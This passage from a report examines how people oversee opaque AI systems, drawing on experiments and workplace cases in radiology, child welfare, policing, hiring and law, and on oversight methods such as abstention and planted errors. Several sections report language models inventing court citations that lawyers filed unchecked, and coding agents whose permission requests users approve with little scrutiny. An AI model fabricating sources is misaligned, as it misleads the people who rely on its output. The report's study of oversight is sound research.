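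| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better, people's changes to its output made the results worse overall. Adding explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference on average.

In one study, for example, an AI detecting fake hotel reviews was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people reached 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the system. If so, a recruiter's skill at judging applicants may matter more than the explanation under the score,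 and an employer that buys a screening system because it outperforms its recruiters has little reason to expect them to be good at correcting its errors.

These averages measure overall performance, not error catching, and results differed widely between experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argued that most gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their decisions had been right.

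When people had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the estimate was 0.30, though the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. Explanations may help once people have learned when to believe them.

Berger and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because none of the studies assigned feedback at random. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not help participants significantly more than confidence figures did, even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Hiring is also a poor setting for learning from feedback, since even feedback on the applicants a company hires takes months.

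### A better team without proof of error catching

A large Swedish trial shows that people can do better with an opaque AI system than without one in real medical practice. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

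This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any of the laboratory experiments, because it involved real patients whose outcomes the researchers could follow. It supports the argument that hospitals can be justified in using a well-tested system that nobody can explain.

The share of cancers a clinic finds does not show how often its radiologists catch the software's errors. For example, two clinics could each find 805 of 1,000 cancers. In the first, the software marks 850 of the cancers, and the radiologists confirm 795 of those and find 10 of the 150 it missed. In the second, the software marks 780, and the radiologists confirm 745 of those and find 60 of the 220 it missed. The radiologists catch 7 percent of the software's misses in the first clinic and 27 percent in the second.

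In the Swedish trial, the software also influenced how many radiologists read each mammogram, and two read those it rated riskiest. Some of the benefit may have come from using the radiologists' time better. An employer could gain in the same way by having recruiters spend longer on doubtful applications, even if the recruiters never learned to spot a wrong score.

### What laboratory experiments leave open

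The typical study that Berger and colleagues reviewed had one session of 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. A recruiter may use the same system for years, and a half-hour experiment can't show whether they would learn its weaknesses in that time or stop checking after a few hundred unremarkable scores.

Errors are also much more frequent in the laboratory than they would be in a good product, because researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them. The systems were wrong 16 percent of the time on the reviews, 20 percent in the mazes and 30 percent on the last 40 mammograms. People who see one wrong output in 500 may have less reason to stay alert than people who see one every few minutes. Reversing correct outputs by mistake also does relatively more harm when errors are rare.

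The cases in an experiment can be unrepresentative. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists respond to mammograms when half the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Radiologists who find cancer in half the cases may become quicker to suspect it in the next case, with or without AI.

Participants in these experiments also have little at stake. Those in the maze experiments received $4 for about 20 minutes, and most of those in the apartment experiments received $2.50 or less however badly they did. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to check more when more is at stake, in which case laboratory results would understate how often people catch errors at work. But a recruiter at work also has a queue of applications and a manager who may dislike overrides. Online experiments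 lack both pressures, which could make people check less.

Participants know they are being tested, and they often know that the system can be wrong. In the maze experiment, people first practised on ten mazes, two of which the system got wrong, and learned the right answer each time. This gave them a warning that few recruiters get. The mammogram experiment instead began with ten correct suggestions to build trust. Such choices can affect how many errors people catch, so a catch rate from one experiment does not carry over to a workplace.

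Some experiments make the task harder than real work. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman and others, who argue that many studies give participants too little information to identify the right answer, so even a perfectly rational person would fail. A recruiter who doubts an AI's assessment of a candidate can set a work test, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not.

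## Oversight of opaque systems in actual use

Workplace studies give a better picture than experiments do of how overseers handle unexplained outputs, because people at work can often look at other records or ask a colleague. But these studies rarely show whether the outputs were right.

### Radiologists in three hospital departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for lung cancer and breast cancer and to estimate the age of children's bones. The researchers watched the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

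In every department, the radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result. The tools had done well in published tests but gave no reasons for their results. The cancer tools marked spots on the image, and the bone tool gave an age, such as 11 years and 8 months. In most cases, the tool and the radiologist disagreed.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the results. When the tool marked a spot they hadn't noticed, they zoomed in on it and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan. A white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. They also changed the contrast and looked at older scans for comparison. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to the diagnosis.

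The radiologists verified the tool's output using evidence from the scan rather than from the tool. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", but the term is inexact because the radiologists never learned why the tool had marked a spot.

The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool often marked areas they had already judged harmless, so they glanced at the marks and dismissed them. The bone radiologists had only one x-ray of a hand and a textbook of standard images to examine, so rechecking meant looking at the same picture again, and they rarely changed their minds.

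The paper suggests that time pressure, the richness of the other evidence and the tool's perceived usefulness explain the difference, but three departments are too few to separate these causes. A recruiter with references, a work test and half an hour per applicant resembles the lung radiologists in all the ways that seem to matter, unlike a recruiter who has only CVs and must read forty applications by the end of the day.

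Lebovitz and colleagues argue that using a tool without this kind of checking is close to automation, whether people accept its results or ignore them. That seems wrong when people ignore the results. A radiologist who ignores the tool makes the same diagnosis as without it, so the patient loses only the benefit of the tool's correct results. If the radiologist accepts every result, the patient is also exposed to the tool's mistakes.

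The study shows that experts can work carefully with an unexplained output if they have something else to check it against. It doesn't establish that the lung department's diagnoses improved, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator to a family that someone has reported. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chances that a child will be removed from home or reported again. It doesn't explain the score. When the estimated risk of removal is among the highest, the tool flags the family for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

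A software fault then created a natural experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that differed from those its model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff chose not to investigate 34 percent of all the families the tool flagged and 43 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the others. After these investigations, the agency accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15 percent of the others, which suggests that staff had noticed real problems. When the score was too high, staff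 made no clear correction outside the top band.

This evidence is encouraging but modest, since staff still followed most of the mistaken flags. "Mistaken" here means only that the software miscalculated the score. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, so some overrides that look unnecessary may have been right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later paper with a more robust analysis, found a slight tendency towards automation bias where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

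Staff could override wrong scores because they knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. For example, the records might list four earlier reports about a family when the tool had counted none. Staff had also learned to judge cases without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after the tool's introduction would do as well.

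The staff don't seem to have noticed the fault behind the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing staff the inputs might have exposed it, because someone could have spotted the zeros. But they also suggest that staff might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. The study can't show which would have happened.

### Guessing how the score works

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed 13 of the hotline's call screeners and supervisors. Their account supports the explanation that staff were checking scores against what they knew about the family. In one case, the tool seemed to give a high score because the records included a child's father. Staff overrode the score because the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated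 despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative the tool had no information about.

Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The county publishes documentation, but the tool's designers and administrators deliberately gave staff little information because they feared people would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So staff worked it out for themselves by betting on what a score would be before running the tool, and some calculated the score with and without a particular relative to see the difference.

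Their guesses about what affected the score were often right. For example, they correctly believed that repeated reports about a family raised it. But they also believed that larger families got higher scores, when in the model having more children lowers the score at least slightly, other things being equal. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change to the inputs.

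These beliefs affected decisions. Staff who thought a series of reports came from parents in a custody dispute would discount a high score because they assumed the reports had caused it. If the score was high for another reason, they could be discounting a useful warning. Independent knowledge of the family helps staff judge the case, but if they are wrong about what caused the score, they can still misjudge how much information it adds.

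Studies partly disagree on whether staff made the tool's results fairer. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff using the tool made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations alone would have produced. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports the same. However, Fogliato and colleagues found no change in disparities compared with the period before the tool, while a 2026 paper by Rittenhouse and co-authors found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in both investigations and removals from home.

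### An unexplained score that helped

The best evidence that people can benefit from an unexplained score comes from a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county, reported by Grimon and Mills (2026) in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate, and could consult a score from 1 to 20 for only some of the families.

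Children in the first group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. On a broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations, which is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The overall rate of investigations didn't change, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to visit.

The teams didn't do this by following the score, as access to the tool didn't lead them to investigate more high-scoring children. The notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Most of the score's predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection services. The score didn't take into account the new allegation, which the teams had in front of them.

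The social workers knew that the score ranked the risk that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years, but not why a particular child had received a given score. The display also gave the estimated probability of placement, from under 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at a score of 20. The social workers could therefore interpret the output in the narrow sense, which recruiters can do only if someone has tested their system's scores.

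Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain, because legal and practical constraints ruled out having a group of families for whom the software decided alone. The model was a fairly simple statistical model. The social workers couldn't see its weights, but experts with access could have explained a score much more easily than a language model's output.

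### When reviewers get a flag without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office used a risk model to select benefit applications for manual review. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed them received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The other information they had didn't help them recognise applications the model had wrongly flagged. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory.

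The officials could examine an applicant's documents, but they were looking for irregularities, which many honest applications contain. If, for example, 30 percent of all applications have a missing signature or a wrong date, an official who reviews a random selection will find a fault in about 30 percent of them, and the model will seem to have been right. No single file would show that the model selected foreign nationals more often.

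The tax office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often for the full amount they had received, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, as the office also applied very harsh repayment rules and investigated whole groups of parents for fraud. Telling officials that nationality had raised a score might have alerted some of them to the discrimination, but it wouldn't have changed the repayment rules.

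In other cases the reviewers lacked power. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator used the algorithm. After public protest, the government abandoned the calculated grades within days of publishing the main results.

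### What a 95 percent agreement rate can show

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire about the case, and the software computes a risk level that determines how much protection the victim gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the computed level in 95 percent of cases.

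The high rate of agreement suggests rubber-stamping but can't prove it on its own. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 risk levels wrong. An officer who corrects exactly those 50 agrees with the software 95 percent of the time, but so does an officer who changes 50 levels at random, typically correcting two or three errors and spoiling 47 or 48 correct levels.

The rate limits how many errors the officers can have corrected. If the software gets 200 of the 1,000 levels wrong, officers who change only 50 must leave at least 150 errors in place. To judge the 95 percent, one needs to know how often the software is wrong. Independent experts could reassess a random sample of cases, including some the officers left unchanged, without seeing the computed levels. Researchers could then check whether the officers' changes were concentrated on the errors. Records of which documents officers opened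 and how they rated cases before seeing the computed level would also help.

VioGén's rules also make the agreement rate harder to interpret. Officers could raise the computed level but not lower it, so some who left it unchanged may have thought it too high. Officers also entered the answers that the software used to compute the level. An officer who expected the result to be too low could have answered a doubtful question differently, and the agreement rate would not count this as disagreement.

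Killings of women whom VioGén had assessed offer some evidence of its errors. The New York Times reported in 2024 that of 98 such killings in a judicial review, 55 were of women the system had rated at negligible or low risk. These are grave failures, but they don't show how often the system is wrong. Even a well-calibrated system will rate some people who are later killed as low risk, because it gives that rating to a great many people.

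People can also agree with a system for reasons other than trust in it. In Allegheny County, staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team regularly discussed how often staff overrode the tool's flags. Some sent investigators to families against their own judgment because they didn't want managers to accuse them of ignoring the tool. Staff also had to justify overrides in writing, which they found tedious. Telling recruiters to follow a score less blindly won't achieve much if their employer also questions every override.

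Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to classify suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendation on whether someone should enter a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but frequent agreement isn't enough to show it. We would need to know how often officers followed recommendations they had good reason to reject.

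### Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied a setting much closer to the recruiter's. At Jobindex, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has started them off with a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

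The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. It measures gender balance with a ratio:

(women contacted ÷ women with available CVs) ÷ (men contacted ÷ men with available CVs)

A value of 1 means that women and men are equally likely to hear from a recruiter. A value of 0.85 means that recruiters contact 85 women for every 100 men, if equal numbers of each have available CVs.

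| Candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The candidates recruiters chose from the list were a more balanced group than the AI's top candidates, and the recruiters' later searches were more balanced still. The ratio also rose with the attention candidates received, from its lowest among those a recruiter only saw in the results to its highest among those the recruiter contacted.

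Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce the fairest results. The comparison with the AI alone supports the value of human selection. The comparison with recruiters working alone is weaker evidence, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The vacancies therefore probably differed from the start. Where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top recommendations already had a slightly higher ratio (0.710) than they did overall (0.699).

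The study also doesn't measure whether recruiters caught errors. Its main ratio compares the people contacted with everyone who has an available CV, not just those qualified for the job, and Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired. A recruiter could improve the ratio while missing the best candidates of both sexes. Contacted candidates in more balanced groups were no less likely to respond positively, which is some reassurance, but their responses show interest in the job rather than suitability for it.

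### Citations that lawyers didn't check

Lawyers who use language models can check the output more easily than recruiters can, because a citation is either real or not. Many still haven't checked, even though they can look up a case in a legal database within minutes and have a professional duty to do so.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The court-appointed official who read the brief discovered the errors because he found its argument persuasive enough to look up the cases. The firms had to pay about $31,000.

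The High Court in London dealt with a similar failure in June 2025. In a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The claimant had used AI to help with the research, and his solicitor had relied on that research. By the end of 2025, a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide about material invented by AI, many of them involving people without a lawyer.

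In both cases, the lawyers who submitted the document had received the research from someone else and may have assumed that this person had checked it. Making an output easy to verify is therefore not enough if nobody is clearly responsible for verifying it. A recruiter who receives a shortlist from a colleague could also wrongly assume that the colleague has compared the AI's claims with the CVs.

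### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, often ask for permission before they act. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. As with VioGén, this figure should be interpreted with caution, because most requests may be harmless, such as requests to run a test, and nobody has published how many of the approved ones a careful user would have refused.

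Other figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggest that the approval rate is a poor measure of oversight. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, on which it needed more correction.

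An agent's request is usually easier to understand than a suitability score. A programmer can read a command and work out that it will delete a folder. But agents make many requests, and someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one closely.

### What overseers say they need

In interviews, overseers ask for explanations of the model and for many things that don't depend on them. The Allegheny staff wanted to know which relatives had raised a score and which few factors mattered most. Some wanted to remove an item and see how the score changed. They also wanted help justifying decisions to the caseworkers who had to visit the families, and they wanted replies to their feedback to do more than defend the tool.

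Knowing more about the score might not make the staff better at catching errors. One screener expected to pay more attention to the score if it were clearer where it came from, which would help only if the score were reliable. In experiments, explanations have often made people more likely to accept a system's outputs, including wrong ones. But the staff were already inventing their own explanations, so withholding information didn't protect them from being misled.

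The radiologists who assessed bone age wanted to know which bones their tool relied on. Lebovitz and colleagues found that developers could produce a heat map for the underlying algorithm, but the hospital's version didn't include one. A heat map might have shown the radiologists where to look again, but they would still have had only one x-ray to examine.

In a workshop reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with backgrounds in computer science and psychology to oversee a language model that had graded student tests. The task was realistic, though it wasn't the participants' normal job. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the grades for 82 answers against a sample solution, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

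Many overseers tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Afterwards they asked for a clear description of their role, insight into what the AI could do and how it decided, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers.

Only part of effective oversight requires anyone to explain a particular output. Overseers could learn from test results what mistakes to expect, and a manager could define their role. Faas and colleagues treat motivation as part of effective oversight. That seems right for hiring as well, because a recruiter whose whole job is to confirm scores has little reason to look for wrong ones.

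### Errors that nobody records

Field studies rarely measure how often people catch errors, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. When hotline staff decide not to investigate a family, they may never learn that a child was in danger. The Colorado trial partly avoided this problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The first Allegheny study avoided it by counting only miscalculated scores, so it missed other errors. Few workplaces have comparable records or a known set of miscalculated outputs.

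The published cases are also a skewed sample. They include invented citations that a judge or an opponent noticed, but usually not those that a lawyer found and deleted before filing, and not those that no one noticed. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

Studies done with an organisation's cooperation may have the opposite bias, because organisations that let researchers examine their oversight may well be better at it than those that don't. De-Arteaga and colleagues and Kawakami and colleagues both praise Allegheny County for what they consider unusual openness, and a Jobindex employee co-wrote the Danish study. An employer that wants to know how its own recruiters perform would have to follow up some of the applicants they reject, for example by giving a random sample of them the same work test that invited applicants take.

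## Oversight methods that do not depend on interpreting the model

An employer that can't find out why a model scored an applicant 62 can still switch models, change when the recruiter sees the score, or change who checks the recruiter. Most such methods come from other fields, such as airport security and software engineering, and researchers have hardly tested them in hiring.

### Replacing the model

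The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Rudin holds that they can often do this without losing accuracy when the data consist of facts with a clear meaning, such as age or the number of past convictions. One of Rudin's examples is a rule with three conditions, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, the commercial risk score in the *Loomis* case. Similarly, Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

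Simple models can be much less accurate than complex ones on text. In one standard test, models judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive. A simple method that adds up a fixed weight for each word got 82 percent right in 2013, and BERT, an early language model, got 95 percent in 2018. A model that only adds up word weights has trouble with a sentence like "never has a film about accountants been this exciting".

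An employer could use a language model to extract facts from the CV, such as years of experience and whether the applicant has the licence, and a scorecard to add up the points. The recruiter could then check each fact against the CV and would know what the score means. The model would still partly determine what counts as leading a team, and any information the scorecard doesn't cover would be lost. This only works if the employer wants a score. A scorecard can't draft a reference or summarise an interview, so replacing the model is rarely an option for open-ended text.

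The EDPS sees clear advantages in rule-based systems and decision trees for credit scoring and job performance evaluations. But readable models don't ensure that people catch errors. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the formula corrected its worst mistake less than people who couldn't.

### Judging before seeing the score

A recruiter who sees "not recommended" first may read the CV looking for reasons to agree. To prevent this, the software can hide the recommendation until the recruiter has recorded a decision.

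Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants decided first and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to click to see it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, though they still accepted some of it. The versions that worked best were the least popular, and they helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than people who don't.

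Unpopularity matters because staff can find ways around a rule they dislike. A recruiter could enter "reject" for every applicant in a few seconds and revise the answers once the scores appear. Assessing forty applications properly before seeing the scores, at eight minutes each, would take more than five hours, and the employer probably bought the system to avoid that work.

If recruiters enter a decision before and after seeing the score, the employer can see how often the score changes their minds, which a rate of agreement doesn't show. The EDPS suggests asking people to decide before they see the system's output when the work isn't urgent, partly because this makes automation bias easier to detect.

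### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also decide only the cases where its confidence is high and *abstain* from the rest, which go to a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate.

An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. When confidence was 62 percent or lower, a majority vote of human raters decided instead.

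| Who judged | Sentences | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | All 1,918 | 87.7% |
| People alone | All 1,918 | 80.6% |
| AI alone | The 280 uncertain ones | 60.5% |
| People alone | The 280 uncertain ones | 71.3% |
| People on the uncertain ones, AI on the rest | All 1,918 | 89.3% |

The combination beat both the AI and the people because people were better at the cases that were hard for the AI. When the raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, the combined figure rose to 91.3 percent. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

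The main weakness of abstention is that people don't see the mistakes the AI makes confidently. These figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong. About 111 of those were among the 280 it passed to people, who never saw the other 125. In hiring, a system that consistently marks down career gaps would be confident and wrong, so those applications would never reach the recruiter.

The software can use signals other than confidence. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes medication instructions for patients. Other software compares the text with the patient's medication data and sends it to a reviewer if the dose doesn't match, a safety warning is missing or the text is too hard to read. Rules like these can catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, but only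 the kinds that someone anticipated. The researchers haven't tested the design with users.

Abstention also raises legal problems in high-risk uses. AESIA recommends that a person normally validate each action the system takes in these uses, even when there are many actions. Under the draft British guidance, decisions that nobody reviews count as solely automated, so the employer would have to meet the rules for automated decisions in every case where the system does not abstain.

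### A second reviewer

Another option is to have two people review the same output. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires this for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive the requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

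The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review makes better use of the second reviewer. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five or six independent raters was right 80.6 percent.

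How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and each reviewer independently reverses 60 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the right ones.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Two reviewers, and either can reverse | 84 | 88 | 104 |
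| Two reviewers, and both must agree to reverse | 36 | 2 | 66 |

Letting either reviewer reverse the output catches the most errors, but reviewers also reverse so many correct outputs that the total number of errors is higher than with no review. Requiring both to agree on a reversal catches far fewer errors but leaves the fewest in total, because two people rarely reverse the same correct output. An employer that mostly wants to avoid losing good applicants might still let either reviewer reverse the output.

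The figures for two reviewers assume that their mistakes are independent. If both recruiters see the 62 before they read the CV, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and in the extreme case the employer pays for a second review that catches nothing new. Having a second reviewer can also make the first less careful. The lawyers who filed invented citations, for example, may have assumed a colleague had checked them.

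### Planting errors to measure the overseer

Airport security officers look for bombs and guns, which hardly ever appear, and people are worse at finding rare things. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts images of prohibited items into X-rays of real luggage. The officer presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the software removes it and the officer inspects the bag again. At many airports, officers who find too few planted items must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

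The evidence that threat image projection measures real skill is fairly good. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared officers' results on planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The data covered 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one airport, and 1,184 covert tests. Officers who were one standard deviation better at finding planted items had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

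But officers caught 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the planted ones. Planted items are therefore better for comparing officers than for estimating how many real threats they would catch. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per officer were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images were hard enough. Decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, required more than 200 on average.

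When 51 officers rated 600 planted images for Riz à Porta and colleagues, about a third of the images had visible flaws or showed something implausible. The share was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags. Officers who learn to spot fakes may get good scores without getting better at finding bombs. Neither study compared officers who saw planted images with officers who didn't, so the studies support the technique more as a way of measuring attention than as a way of maintaining it.

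AESIA suggests a similar "forced error" mode for AI systems. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to train and assess its staff. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to notice this and enter the right amount. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. Airports avoid this problem by revealing the planted item immediately. An employer could avoid it by using invented applicants, if they look real.

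### Working out whether review helps

An employer can plant errors in a test to measure the share of wrong outputs that the recruiter reverses, which researchers call the *hit rate* (H). The test must also include correct outputs to measure the share of those that the recruiter reverses, called the *false-alarm rate* (F).

Suppose the employer takes 200 old applications from people it hired and whose work it knows. It attaches a correct label to 150 of them and a wrong one to 50, and gives them to a recruiter who doesn't know these people. The recruiter reverses 30 of the 50 wrong labels and 9 of the 150 correct ones, so H is 60 percent and F is 6 percent. If all errors are equally costly, the condition that a reviewer must correct more outputs than they spoil becomes:

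system's error rate > F/(H + F) = 0.06/0.66 ≈ 9 percent

This recruiter improves the decisions if the system is wrong 15 percent of the time and makes them worse if it is wrong 3 percent of the time. But two hundred cases give only a rough estimate. Allowing for chance, the error rate above which the recruiter helps could be anywhere between about 4 and 19 percent, so the employer should use more cases or pool the results of several recruiters.

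Airports can't do the whole calculation. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that officers rejected. Officers were right to reject many of those bags, which contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been taken out, so the total doesn't show how many rejections were mistakes.

In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. Reversing every rating they disagreed with would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5 percent of the time.

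This assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. A label that the employer has flipped may be easier to notice than a mistake the system would make, in which case the test overstates how well the recruiter catches errors. Planting mistakes that the system made in earlier tests would be more realistic.

### Auditing a sample

Where there are too many outputs for people to review, an organisation can examine a sample and look for patterns across cases.

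The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, when the harm has already occurred. A job applicant whom the system wrongly rejected in March gains nothing from an audit in June, and applicants outside the sample may never learn that there was a problem. AESIA also advises against relying on later review in high-risk uses, because the effects may be hard to reverse. An employer could reduce the harm by reviewing the sample before sending out rejections, but all applicants would then have to wait longer.

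Small samples also miss rare problems. If 1 percent of rejections are wrong, a random sample of 100 rejections has a 37 percent chance of containing no wrong ones. If one applicant in 50 is returning from parental leave, a sample of 200 will include about four such people, too few to show that the system treats them worse. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and ensuring that the sample covers different groups. Auditors can't tell from an uninterpretable score whether a rejection was wrong, so they need to gather new evidence, such as a work test.

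### Checklists or tests

Authorities will have to decide whether an organisation's oversight complies with Article 14. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers have overseers work with the system and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

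Checklists are inexpensive, and companies know how to use them. But a recruiter could satisfy every item above and still accept all 50 wrong labels in the employer's test. Langer and colleagues also point out that no list can be complete, because one could always add items about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

Tests measure the result directly, but they need people experienced in behavioural research, and the findings may not transfer to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for example after the provider updates the model or the employer hires new recruiters. Some aims of the law are hard to test because there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and tests, with a test used where the checklist gives no clear answer.

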